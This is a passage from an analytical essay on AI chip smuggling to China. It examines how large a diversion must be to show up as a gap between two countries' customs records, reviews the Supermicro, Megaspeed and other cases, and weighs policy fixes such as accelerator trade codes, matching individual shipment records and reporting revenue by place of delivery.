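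- The $12 billion measures something other than Nvidia's revenue, such as the price of complete servers.

The third reason probably explains only part of the mismatch. If Nvidia received 70% of the price of each server, its share of $12 billion would be $8.4 billion, still $2 billion more than the whole "other" line. Some of the purchases may also never have been completed. IBTimes UK puts the Megaspeed transactions in the Reuters records at $13.3 billion, but that total includes overlapping commitments and deals that may not have gone through. The senators don't explain how they arrived at their figure.

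The second reason would be remarkable if true, because the obvious alternative to Singapore is China. If Megaspeed had been classed as Chinese, Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell it the most advanced chips. But in October 2025, Nvidia described Megaspeed as wholly owned by a company that had its headquarters outside China and no Chinese shareholders.

Purchases through other companies are therefore the most likely explanation, and there is direct evidence for it. In November 2025, Nvidia referred to the GPUs "shipped to Megaspeed by our partners". That month, according to The Business Times, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported 17,544 Blackwell chips from one of Nvidia's hardware assembly partners, five months after Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, indicated in testimony that Nvidia might not have told such partners about the block.

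Megaspeed's purchases would also be consistent with the 99% statement if the company bought through server makers. Megaspeed had imported about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware by the end of 2024 (The Business Times prints "December 2026", apparently by mistake). If the senators' total is right, it acquired nearly $10 billion more in the first half of 2025. But Nvidia says customers based outside the United States ordered less than $190 million of controlled products billed to Singapore between late January and late July. Both figures can be right if American server makers placed the orders, or if Nvidia billed Taiwanese server makers outside Singapore.

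This weakens the theory that Nvidia dropped the Singapore line to hide Megaspeed. If Taiwanese server makers bought the chips and were billed in Taiwan, the line never included Megaspeed's purchases. If American server makers bought them through Singapore offices, the line did include the purchases, but readers could not have distinguished them from an order by a large American cloud company. The line would have revealed Megaspeed's purchases only if Nvidia had sold to it directly, and direct sales on that scale would make the 99% statement false.

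The senators' request for Nvidia's revenue from Megaspeed should help decide between these possibilities. If Nvidia reports billions of dollars in direct sales, it will have to explain both the 99% statement and the small "other" line. If it reports very little, the relevant sales records belong to the server makers, but the senators wrote only to Nvidia.

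## How large must a diversion be to show up?

Nvidia's accounts don't follow a chip after its first sale, so anyone looking for diversion in public figures has to rely mostly on the mirror gap. A simple rule is to flag a month when the gap exceeds its usual level by two standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how far the gap typically strays from its average. The same rule works for falls in the gap.) If the errors follow a bell curve, the gap will exceed this threshold in about 2.3% of months without diversion, or roughly once every four years.

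### One month of trade

Taiwan recorded about $1.9 billion of computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025. Assume that the normal error, meaning one standard deviation of the gap, is 10% of the trade. Then

threshold = 2 × 10% × $1.9 billion = $380 million

That would buy about 10,000 H200s in complete servers. The 10% is an assumption, as are the 5% and 20% in the table below. Nobody seems to have published the real figure for AI servers.

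The rule would miss a diversion of exactly $380 million half the time, because the month's ordinary error is as likely to put the gap below the threshold as above it. A diversion has to be about 3.6 standard deviations for the rule to detect it in 95% of months.

| Assumed normal error | Threshold | Diversion the rule would catch in 95% of months | Threshold in H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $190 million | $346 million | 5,100 |
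| 10% | $380 million | $693 million | 10,100 |
| 20% | $760 million | $1,385 million | 20,300 |

The table treats log gaps as percentages, which is close enough at 5% but rough at 20%. In the 20% case, an exact calculation shows that a diversion must reach $626 million of missing goods or $934 million of surplus goods to show up. Either way, smugglers could divert about a third of the month's trade and still have an even chance of going undetected.

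The threshold also grows with legitimate trade. In 2023, Taiwan's reported GPU exports to Malaysia averaged $106 million a month, so a 10% error would have put the threshold at $21 million, the price of about six racks. The error was probably larger than 10% then, because one late shipment matters more when trade is small. Even so, the AI boom has made it much easier to hide a given quantity of servers.

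### Adding up twelve months

Random errors partly cancel over a year. If each month's error is independent of the others, the error in the annual total grows with the square root of the number of months, while a steady diversion grows with the number of months itself:

annual threshold = 2 × $190 million × √12 = $1.32 billion

The annual threshold is 5.8% of the year's $22.8 billion of trade, or $110 million a month, compared with $380 million when the analyst looks at one month alone. It falls to $55 million a month if the error is 5% and rises to $219 million if the error is 20%. Timing errors cancel even more completely, because they reverse the following month.

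Bias that persists from month to month doesn't cancel out. Suppose an honest distributor opens a server hub in Malaysia, and the new paperwork permanently shifts the gap by 6%. The shift is $114 million a month, too little to trigger the monthly rule. Over twelve months it adds up to $1.37 billion, which exceeds the annual threshold and triggers a false alarm. Adding a second year of data would make the false alarm more certain. The usual remedy, subtracting the gap's past average, removes only bias that existed before the hub opened.

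An analyst who expects such shifts has to set a higher threshold. Suppose the 10% error combines 8% of random monthly noise with a 6% bias that lasts all year (8² + 6² = 10²). The error in the annual total is then

√(8%² ÷ 12 + 6%²) = 6.4%

and the threshold is $2.9 billion a year, or $244 million a month. However many months the analyst adds, it can't fall below 12% of the trade, which is $228 million a month.

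The baseline can also hide diversion. If smugglers had already been diverting $200 million a month throughout the baseline years, their trade would be part of the "usual level", and the rule would not flag it until they expanded.

### Known and alleged cases

The largest American prosecution concerns servers from Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged the company's co-founder Wally Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers at their direction in 2024 and 2025, then had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that the indictment gives a value for only part of what reached China, at least $510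 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's (2026) *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The Taiwan manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

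Even the $510 million might not have triggered the rule. If half moved in April and half in May, each month's $255 million was below the $380 million threshold. Combining the two months raises the threshold to $537 million, so the diversion would still fall just short. With a 5% error, each month's share would trigger the rule.

A second figure, for China's black market, comes from the Financial Times, which reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that April. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (Singh, 2025) notes that Reuters could not verify the report. Nvidia replied that building data centres with smuggled products makes little technical or financial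 sense, because the company supports only authorised products.

The $1 billion is probably too high for a comparison with customs data, because it seems to be based on black-market prices. Epoch AI says these can be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges. At the maker's prices, the chips would be worth $500 million to $670 million, or about $170 million to $220 million a month. Some of the chips may have been in the Supermicro servers from the indictment, so adding the two sums could count them twice.

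The $7.5 billion linked to Megaspeed is harder to interpret. The figure comes from The Information. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* shows that it covers a network of companies: $4.6 billion of chips through Megaspeed from 2023 to 2025, $2 billion through its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, and the rest through a data-centre operator in Shanghai. The report alleges that 240,000 banned chips reached China. But Speedmatrix alone accounted for $4.6 billion of imports between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Financial Times trade data cited in NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. If The Information counted the same machines under Megaspeed, its total may include some of them twice.

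Imported chips also aren't necessarily diverted. According to a count quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, and Nvidia had located about 86,000 of them. Epoch AI values the missing 50,000 at about $1.7 billion, but they may not all have gone to China.

Megaspeed denies smuggling, and said in December 2025 that inspections by American and Malaysian officials and by Nvidia had found no violations (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies 'illegal transfer of AI chips' to China*). It repeated in November 2026 that its business is lawful (The Straits Times, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left company in August 2025*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate that his company had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*,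 2026).

The American government has nevertheless put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to buy controlled technology. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that diversion had happened, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. A criminal investigation is under way, but the official statement on it announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

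At the other end of the scale, C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is a little less than the price of one eight-GPU H200 server.

| Case | Amount and period | Average per month | Legal status |
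|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases in the Supermicro case | $2.5 billion, 2024–2025 | $104 million | Indictment, one guilty plea |
| Black-market sales in China | At least $1 billion, three months to July 2025 | $333 million | Press report |
| Megaspeed and linked companies | $7.5 billion, 2023–2025 | $208 million | Criminal investigation, no charges announced, Megaspeed denies smuggling |
| Shipments that C4ADS traced | $13.4 million, 2023–2025 | $0.4 million | Research finding |

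None of the monthly averages reaches the $380 million threshold, even if we generously assume that all the goods took one route and created a gap. The C4ADS shipments average about a thousandth of that amount. At a 5% error, the black-market sales and the Megaspeed network would exceed the threshold, but the Supermicro purchases would not. Over two years, the threshold for a 10% error is $1.86 billion if the errors are independent, so the Supermicro purchases would exceed it. If there is also a 6% bias, the threshold rises to $5.7 billion, which is more than the Supermicro purchases.

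The diversions in two smaller prosecutions would probably have been too small to show up even if each had taken place in a single month. A Californian server dealer arrested in October 2026 allegedly helped smuggle more than $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*, and *5G CATS* adds that they went through Malaysia and Singapore. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling*, describes three arrests in March 2026 over 750 servers worth about $170 million.

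### Estimating the total

Total smuggling is probably much larger than any one case. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The 660,000 estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

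Epoch AI combined two estimates. On the supply side, its researchers added up allegations from indictments and news reports, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. On the demand side, they multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave 700,000. They then averaged simulations of the two estimates.

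Both methods depend on numbers that nobody knows well. The supply-side method assumes that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, a rate that Epoch AI bases partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The researchers say the evidence can't rule out a rate of 10% or 80%. Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are in the same range, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI borrowed much of its demand-side model from CNAS, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure.

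The number of actual chips is more useful for a comparison with customs data. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000, about half of them from the newer Blackwell generation. At roughly $50,000 per GPU in a complete server, midway between the H200 and B200 prices used earlier, they would be worth $14 billion, or $1.17 billion a month. Even the low end of the range, 110,000 chips, would be worth about $460 million a month.

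So the total is large enough to detect if it all takes one route and leaves a gap there. If smugglers instead spread the $1.17 billion evenly over six routes, each route carries $194 million of smuggled goods. With $1.9 billion of recorded trade and a 10% error on each route, that is about half the threshold, so most months pass without a flag. An analyst can detect more by treating the six routes as one. The combined threshold is 2 × $190 million × √6, or $931 million, and the rule would flag the diversion in about seven months out of ten. At Epoch AI's low estimate, the diversion would usually go undetected even with the routes combined.

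### Which diversions leave a trace

All these calculations assume that the full value of diverted chips appears in the mirror gap. Whether it does depends on how the smuggler moves them and who fills in the forms honestly.

| What happens to the chips | Customs data | Chipmaker's revenue by country | Which record responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never arrive in the declared country | The exporter records more than the importer | No change | Customs |
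| They arrive and leave again | The first journey matches, and the second may appear as a re-export or a gap | No change | Customs, if somebody declares the second journey |
| Someone declares them as other goods | Gaps in two codes if the two sides use different descriptions, no gap if they use the same one | No change | Customs, sometimes |
| They stay put and users in China rent them | An ordinary import | Counted as Chinese only if a Chinese company is the direct customer | Usually neither |

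No row shows a change in both records. For both to change, a Chinese company would have to buy restricted chips under its own name and then ship them to China with accurate paperwork, which a smuggler would be unlikely to do. Revenue does not change in the first three rows, so they have no revenue threshold to calculate.

The Supermicro case belongs mainly in the second row. The U.S. Department of Justice says the servers were delivered to the buyer in Southeast Asia, so the import figures there could have been accurate. Any gap in the trade figures would have to come from the journey to China, and the department does not say how the unmarked boxes were declared. The alleged Megaspeed route would be even harder to follow, because NDTV cites unnamed sources who say the processors crossed several borders over several weeks.

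Smugglers can also take the machines apart. Tom's Hardware reports that in some American cases they removed the accelerators from servers after an inspection, and NDTV reports that Indonesian police who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary found racks without their GPUs. A server that enters a country under the code for computers can therefore leave as parts, which have a different code. Combining the two codes accounts for this if the exporter declares the parts, but not if someone carries them out in luggage.

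Remote use can be as large as any of the smuggling cases without producing a gap. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) describes a plan for a cloud company to install about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. The cloud company buys its servers from Aivres, an American firm. If Aivres bought the chips from Nvidia, Nvidia's table would list them under the United States, and Malaysia's customs data would show a lawful import of computers.

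### How many flags would be real?

A rule that rarely accuses an honest pair of countries can still produce mostly false alarms if few pairs hide any diversion. Let p be the share of pairs that hide one, d the chance that the rule flags such a pair in a given month, and f the chance that it flags an honest pair. Then

share of flags that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose an analyst checks 100 pairs and five of them hide a diversion exactly at the threshold, so d is 50%. The analyst should expect 2.5 real flags a month. The 95 honest pairs, each with a 2.3% chance, produce 2.2 false ones, so 54% of the flags are real. Smaller or rarer diversions bring this down quickly:

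| Pairs hiding a diversion, out of 100 | Size of each, per month | Real flags | False flags | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $380 million | 2.5 | 2.2 | 54% |
| 5 | $190 million | 0.8 | 2.2 | 27% |
| 1 | $380 million | 0.5 | 2.3 | 18% |
| 1 | $190 million | 0.2 | 2.3 | 7% |

Repeating the check every month for a year would flag more honest pairs. Each has about a 24% chance of at least one flag in twelve months, so 23 of the 95 would be flagged, along with all five guilty pairs in the first row. Only 18% of the flagged pairs would be guilty. Customs errors also probably don't follow a bell curve, because a new classification rule can move a gap by far more than ordinary noise does. If honest pairs crossed the line 5% of the time, the guilty share of flagged pairs in a single check would fall from 54% to 34% in the first row.

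Waiting for two consecutive flags helps much less in practice than it would if monthly errors were independent. With independent errors, it would leave 1.25 real flags and 0.05 false ones a month in the first row, so 96% would be real. But a hub or a new origin rule that causes a false flag in June will usually cause another in July.

Choosing the pairs well helps more. If the analyst looks at only ten pairs where diversion is plausible, and three of them hide diversion at the threshold size, about 90% of flags are real. The analyst has to choose the pairs using outside information, such as court cases or a surge in imports to a country with few data centres. A real gap may also have a cause other than diversion. For example, an importer may understate prices to save tax, which is also an offence, even though the servers are where they should be.

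### Would smugglers adapt?

Smugglers have already adapted to physical inspections. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Supermicro defendants set out thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse for the manufacturer's auditors after the real ones had gone to China. Some of the dummies were allegedly used again for an inspection by American officials, after two of the conspirators had used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto them. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has altered customs declarations to make two countries' statistics agree, but smugglers have so far had little reason to think about those statistics.

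Smugglers could afford many shell companies and freight agents. If black-market prices are 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's, $380 million of servers brings in an extra $190 million to $380 million. Kozlowskyj expects smuggling networks to move to new countries and to ship components instead of finished hardware. The forecast comes with little evidence, though the stripped racks in Indonesia fit it. Chips shipped as components would be harder to spot, because there are many more legitimate parts and processors to hide them among. In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, Harithas identifies 11 smuggling tactics, from the first purchase to transshipment, and argues that they are more dangerous in combination. For example, a smuggler could split an order among several buyers and also misdescribe each shipment.

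Staying below a statistical threshold is hard because a smuggler knows how much he is moving but not how much his competitors are, and their combined shipments may push the gap above it. He also can't predict the size or direction of that month's honest errors. His safest course is to use a busy route, where the threshold in dollars is high, and to keep volumes steady so that the gap doesn't jump. Both make him less visible in the totals, but splitting the cargo into small, regular consignments requires more paperwork and more accomplices who might talk.

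The easiest adaptation may be in China. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is not illegal there, so a Chinese importer has had no obvious reason, apart from tax, to call a server something else. Once importers learn that analysts compare Chinese import records with other countries' export records, they need only copy the false description the smuggler used in Malaysia to make the two match.

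## How far can the checks improve without company records?

Most errors in customs totals are honest mistakes, and governments could remove several of them without asking any company for its records, though smugglers may learn to falsify both countries' forms.

### A code for AI accelerators

The simplest change is a customs code for AI accelerators and the machines that contain them. The United States could have one by next summer. According to USITC's *484(f) Committee*, officials from the trade commission, the customs agency and the Census Bureau consider requests for new ten-digit codes twice a year. The goods should typically have $1 million in annual trade, customs officers must be able to apply the description, and at least three importers or exporters must report shipments in an average month. If a request arrives by 15 March, the code can take effect on 1 July.

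Nobody seems to have requested a statistical reporting number for AI accelerators recently. Neither USITC's *Fall 2025 484(f) Statistical Reporting Numbers Under Consideration* (2025) nor its spring 2026 list includes them.

The hard part of creating a separate trade code would be describing the goods it covers. Officials prefer descriptions based on physical characteristics, but a restricted board can look much like a permitted one. In 2025 they turned down part of a request about batteries with silicon anodes as "Not Administrable", perhaps because an officer can't see what an anode is made of. But U.S. Customs and Border Protection has made importers apply the performance bands of the 25% chip tariff since January 2026, so a code based on performance is workable. There is also a precedent for giving controlled goods their own codes. In July 2026 USITC did this for several chemicals used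 to make fentanyl and other illegal drugs, in some cases for exports as well as imports.

Each request must propose a unit of quantity, and the most useful one would be the number of accelerators inside the goods. Unlike a count of pieces, this number would be the same whether racks are shipped whole or as trays. Analysts would no longer have to guess the AI share of the trade or the price per chip. Freight, exchange rates and middlemen's markups would also no longer affect the mirror gap, since they change a server's value but not the number of chips in it. Reporting the number would take importers little work, because they can read it off the product's specification.

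Late arrivals, transit and false descriptions would still cause errors. A new code would also start a new data series, so analysts would need a few years of figures to learn what gap is normal.

An American code wouldn't cover a server flown from Taiwan to Malaysia. Those two governments would have to add matching codes or wait for an international one. The World Customs Organization maintains the international six-digit codes. Its *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* describes 428 new codes, but the changes it highlights concern products such as vaccines, dietary supplements and drinking straws, not AI chips. On the usual five-year cycle, the next chance to add a code is 2033. The 2028 edition does divide plastic waste into the categories of the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, to help customs officers enforce it. No such treaty covers AI chips, and China, a member of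 the organization, has little reason to support a code that would help enforce American controls.

Malaysia and Singapore could publish their re-exports by origin and destination together, as Hong Kong does. This would separate Taiwanese servers that pass through Malaysia from servers built there, a distinction that matters more as Malaysia's assembly industry grows. It would also remove the false gaps that origin rules create. The statistical offices would have to collect and check the origin of every re-export. The figures would still exclude goods in transit, such as the 102 servers that Malaysian customs seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June and October 2026.

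### Sharing import records

Customs services could also share the entries behind their totals. The United States and Canada have done so since January 1990, and each publishes the other's import figures as its own export figures. They do this because customs officers check imports more closely than exports, according to Mozes and Oberg in *U.S. – Canada Data Exchange*.

In 1986 the United States published a trade deficit with Canada of $22.9 billion, while Canada published a surplus of only $11.4 billion. Unreported American exports came to 22.4% of the published value. GAO's *Measuring U.S.-Canada Trade*, a report by Congress's auditors, attributes this mainly to exporters who failed to file. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Successfully Sharing Foreign Trade Data* (2013), the statistics sometimes depended on whether truckers managed to toss their forms into a box at the border. A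 mirror gap of 20% between two countries can therefore come from missing paperwork rather than smuggling.

The exchange closed the gap, and in 2012 it saved American exporters 574,644 hours of paperwork, worth $10.3 million, on goods that needed no export licence. But setting it up took a lot of work. Canada added roughly 4,000 import codes to meet American needs, and importers had to supply new details. The exchange also made the two countries dependent on each other for data. When the US government shut down in 1995, Canada lost the data on 70% of its exports.

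Copying this arrangement would be a mistake for finding diverted chips, because it would remove the comparison between one country's exports and the other's imports. Suppose $100 million of servers leave Taiwan for Malaysia and only $80 million clear Malaysian customs. Today, the published figures would differ by $20 million. If Taiwan adopted Malaysia's import figure as its own export figure, both would be $80 million, and the statistics would no longer show that any servers were missing.

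The checks would improve if each country kept its own trade records and the customs services matched them entry by entry for a few product codes. A Taiwanese export with no matching Malaysian import would then stand out within weeks, and officials could ask the exporter about it. Timing and classification errors would disappear almost completely, since officials could see which two entries belonged together. Exporters would still have to file.

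Officials would also need permission to act on what they found. The American and Canadian agencies exchange records of individual transactions, which identify the seller but not the importer, and may use them only for statistics. Mozes and Oberg report that this left enforcement agencies, including the office that then ran American export controls, without some of the information they needed.

They considered extending the exchange to other countries and advised against it, except possibly between the United States and Mexico. U.S. Census Bureau's *The United States — Canada Data Exchange* (2011) lists conditions that made the original work, including direct trade, a common language and a shared time zone. The Asian pairs meet some of them:

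| Condition | Taiwan and Malaysia | Malaysia and Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Goods travel directly | Often, by air | Yes, but many are on their way elsewhere |
| Detailed codes match | No | Largely, through the Southeast Asian schedule |
| Officials work the same hours | Yes | Yes |
| Governments have formal relations | No | Yes |

The North American exchange handles transit trade like Singapore's badly, so Malaysia and Singapore may not be the easier pair they appear to be. Goods that cross one partner under customs seal on the way to a third country don't appear in that partner's import records, and Mozes and Oberg found that exporters often failed to declare them separately. Taiwan and Malaysia would be the more valuable pair. They could probably match records for a few product codes without a full exchange, if their trade offices could agree on the legal terms.

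### Revenue by place of delivery

Chipmakers could make their revenue figures more useful by reporting revenue by delivery location. Congress or the body that writes American accounting standards could require this. The companies already have the addresses, so the main drawback for them would be disclosing more about their customers than they would like. Readers would no longer mistake an invoice address for a destination, which is what caused the Singapore dispute.

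Many of Nvidia's deliveries go to factories in Taiwan, so server makers would have to report too. Some of the largest are listed in Taiwan, so an American accounting rule doesn't apply to them. The rule would also need a reporting threshold far below the usual 10% of revenue.

Nvidia may soon provide something similar, though only once. IANS reports that at the Senate hearing of December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive agreed to account for the company's revenue from Southeast Asian countries and companies, and for chips "sold or shipped to" them. That wording covers both sales and deliveries, and a single combined figure would prolong the confusion between the two. A table of chips by model, quarter and country of delivery, with shipments by Nvidia's partners listed separately, would be far more useful.

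Even one such table would remain useful if the committee published it. Suppose it showed that 40,000 GPUs reached Malaysia in April 2025. An analyst could compare that number with Taiwan's $2.74 billion of exports, work out how much of the customs category was AI hardware, and apply that share to nearby months. But the figures for the partners' shipments would partly be Nvidia's estimates.

### What no total can show

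Better totals would still not show who received the chips, whether they were bought for use or resale, or whether they stayed where the seller delivered them. In a Texas case, according to The Wire China, a company called Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo in October 2024 for $10.8 million. Each baseboard can hold eight GPUs. Hao Global told Lenovo that they were for an American user. A courier collected them in North Carolina, drove them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. The sale was domestic, so revenue by place of delivery would correctly have counted it under the United States. Only the shipment abroad could have appeared in trade statistics, and $10.8 million is small enough to go unnoticed there.

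Confidentiality rules also limit the checks, and more so as trade codes become more specific. If only two companies export a product, each can subtract its own sales from the published total and learn its competitor's. The American requirement for three traders is meant to prevent this, and the committee sometimes merges proposed codes to satisfy it. A code for all AI accelerators would probably meet the requirement, but a code for one generation of racks might not. A monthly figure for such racks going from Taiwan to Malaysia could easily describe a single company's sales. A statistical office could publish the figure quarterly or combine several destinations, but then it would be harder to tell when or where a sudden diversion happened.

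### Records of single shipments

Investigators get past these limits with shipment-level records, which name the sender and receiver of individual shipments. Data companies collect these records from some countries and sell them. The records often describe the goods in words, so an investigator can search for "H100" instead of relying on the customs code.

The research group All Eyes on Wagner found six shipments of A100s and H100s this way, worth $642,060 and bound for two Chinese companies. Some left Vietnam for a Hong Kong firm, which the group traced to a Chinese electronics manufacturer through company registers and a press article. Others left Malaysia by air in early 2025. One of those was labelled "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", a product that doesn't exist, since GeForce is Nvidia's gaming brand and the H100 is a data-centre chip. Monthly totals don't include labels for individual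 shipments. But the named sender in Malaysia was a freight forwarder, and the group couldn't find out who had supplied the chips.

C4ADS, which traced 50 shipments with similar data, also searches Chinese procurement records. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) covers contracts that Chinese universities and research institutes signed between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. C4ADS found at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million in these contracts, often within large orders for many products, and checked whether Nvidia had authorised the suppliers. In an earlier project with The New York Times, C4ADS went through more than 100,000 procurement documents.

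A contract is good evidence that a buyer wanted a restricted chip, but it doesn't show the chip's route, and an old A100 might have entered China before the ban. The sample is also skewed towards buyers who publish contracts and name the chip in them. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, which is reasonable, but the findings don't show by how much.

Megaspeed is the best example of what records that name the company add. According to Crypto News Navigator, Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, which Bloomberg got from a vendor called Big Trade Data, show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia had located about 86,000 of them. National totals can't produce this comparison because they combine Megaspeed's servers with everyone else's.

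The difference is not a count of smuggled chips. If Nvidia made its visits before 17,544 Blackwell chips arrived in November 2025, the shortfall is closer to 32,000 than to 50,000. Other missing chips may have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia hadn't visited. The breakdown by model is more troubling, because more than half of the imported hardware was Blackwell, most of it over six months old, yet Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs. These figures are consistent only if "more than half" refers to value. If it refers to the number of chips, Nvidia catalogued more older GPUs than the records show arriving. Nvidia said its inspections had accounted for all the chips, and Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers, according to Thairath. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

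Shipment records also identified Megaspeed's suppliers. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used the data platform ImportGenius to find that Megaspeed initially bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products, most of them from the American branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions. Nvidia's table of revenue by country would not have shown this, however it assigned sales to countries.

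The records in these investigations come from Malaysia, Indonesia, Vietnam and India, so investigators see most routes from one side only. They can find a Malaysian export to Hong Kong but can't check whether Hong Kong recorded it, and they rely on importing countries' records to see what Taiwan sent. A data vendor may also miss entries or count them twice, and outsiders have no complete list to check against.

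Company names can be false too. In a Florida case, prosecutors alleged that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa as a front for sending 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Fortune (2026). Even a false name can help, because people would have an obvious reason to ask why a property company has 400 data-centre GPUs, whereas a monthly total doesn't identify any company to ask about.

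### What officials can see

Customs and export-control agencies have much of this information without buying it. American export paperwork includes the goods' control category, so officials can identify restricted chips directly, while the public has to use codes that group them with desktop parts. Avellar and Grunewald list other documents that BIS, the export-control agency, may examine, including licence applications, air waybills and warehouse receipts. Data centres in one approved-buyer programme must also keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

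For most other sites, BIS knows how many chips exporters have declared over time but not how many are there now. It has also had little direct information about shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia. The licence and reporting requirements of November 2026 should change that. If BIS published the number of chips it had licensed for each country, outsiders could compare it with the number imported. Only imports above the licensed number would be suspicious, because some licensed chips may never be shipped.

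| Question | Monthly totals | Purchased shipment records | Export filings and licences | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which chip is it? | No | If the description names it | Yes, if the exporter is honest | Yes |
| Who received it? | No | The named receiver, who may be a front | The declared receiver, who may be a front | Whoever has it that day |
| Is it still there? | No | No | No | Yes, that day |

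Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export documents low for effectiveness, because sellers can forge papers and hide behind complicated ownership. They rate physical inspection highly, but it is expensive and not foolproof. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers, and one posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check credentials in advance and make sure the machines work.

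### Are totals a useful trigger?

BIS can't inspect every data centre. The government has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would give it enough resources for its work. They recommend running a cheap check all the time and following up anomalies with a video call or a visit. They argue that a check can be worth having even if smugglers can evade it, provided that evasion costs them something.

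Trade totals fit that description well in some respects. Governments already publish them, they cover every declared import in a country, and they require no cooperation from the companies under suspicion. They are also among the few checks outsiders can run, which matters when an agency is slow or has reasons not to look. A false alarm does little harm if the next step is to pull the shipment records for one route. An in-person inspection is needed only if those records look wrong.

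None of the ten mechanisms that Avellar and Grunewald assess uses national trade totals. As a first alarm, they prefer a check in which a trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. Shenzhen is more than twice that far away. The check limits where an individual chip can be, which a mirror gap between two countries' trade records can't do. It doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, but customs figures do cover part of that journey. Harithas would cover the same period with company-level reports, by requiring approved logistics firms to tell BIS about any consignment that doesn't arrive on time.

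The argument against using totals is that people draw conclusions from them before anyone has looked at the shipments. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* cited Taiwan's $3.6 billion of GPU exports to Malaysia in early 2025 to support a lawyer's remark that Chinese companies could easily get restricted chips through local subsidiaries. The exports are equally consistent with American companies building data centres in Johor. If an agency sent its few inspectors wherever exports had surged, they would spend much of their time visiting legitimate customers.

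Totals can also draw attention away from the right country. While commentators were studying Malaysia's figures in 2025, the Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro indictment was buying Supermicro's servers. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that the company is based in Bangkok. Its sources say American officials suspect the company of helping to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers to China. A month of low trade figures could not have ruled out smuggling through Thailand.

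An unexplained gap is therefore a good reason to request the shipment records for that route, but a normal gap doesn't justify cancelling an inspection that other evidence supports. For this purpose, a customs code that records the number of chips is clearly worth its small cost. Matching individual entries in Taiwan's and Malaysia's trade records would be worth considerably more, because each flag would identify a consignment that officials could look for.
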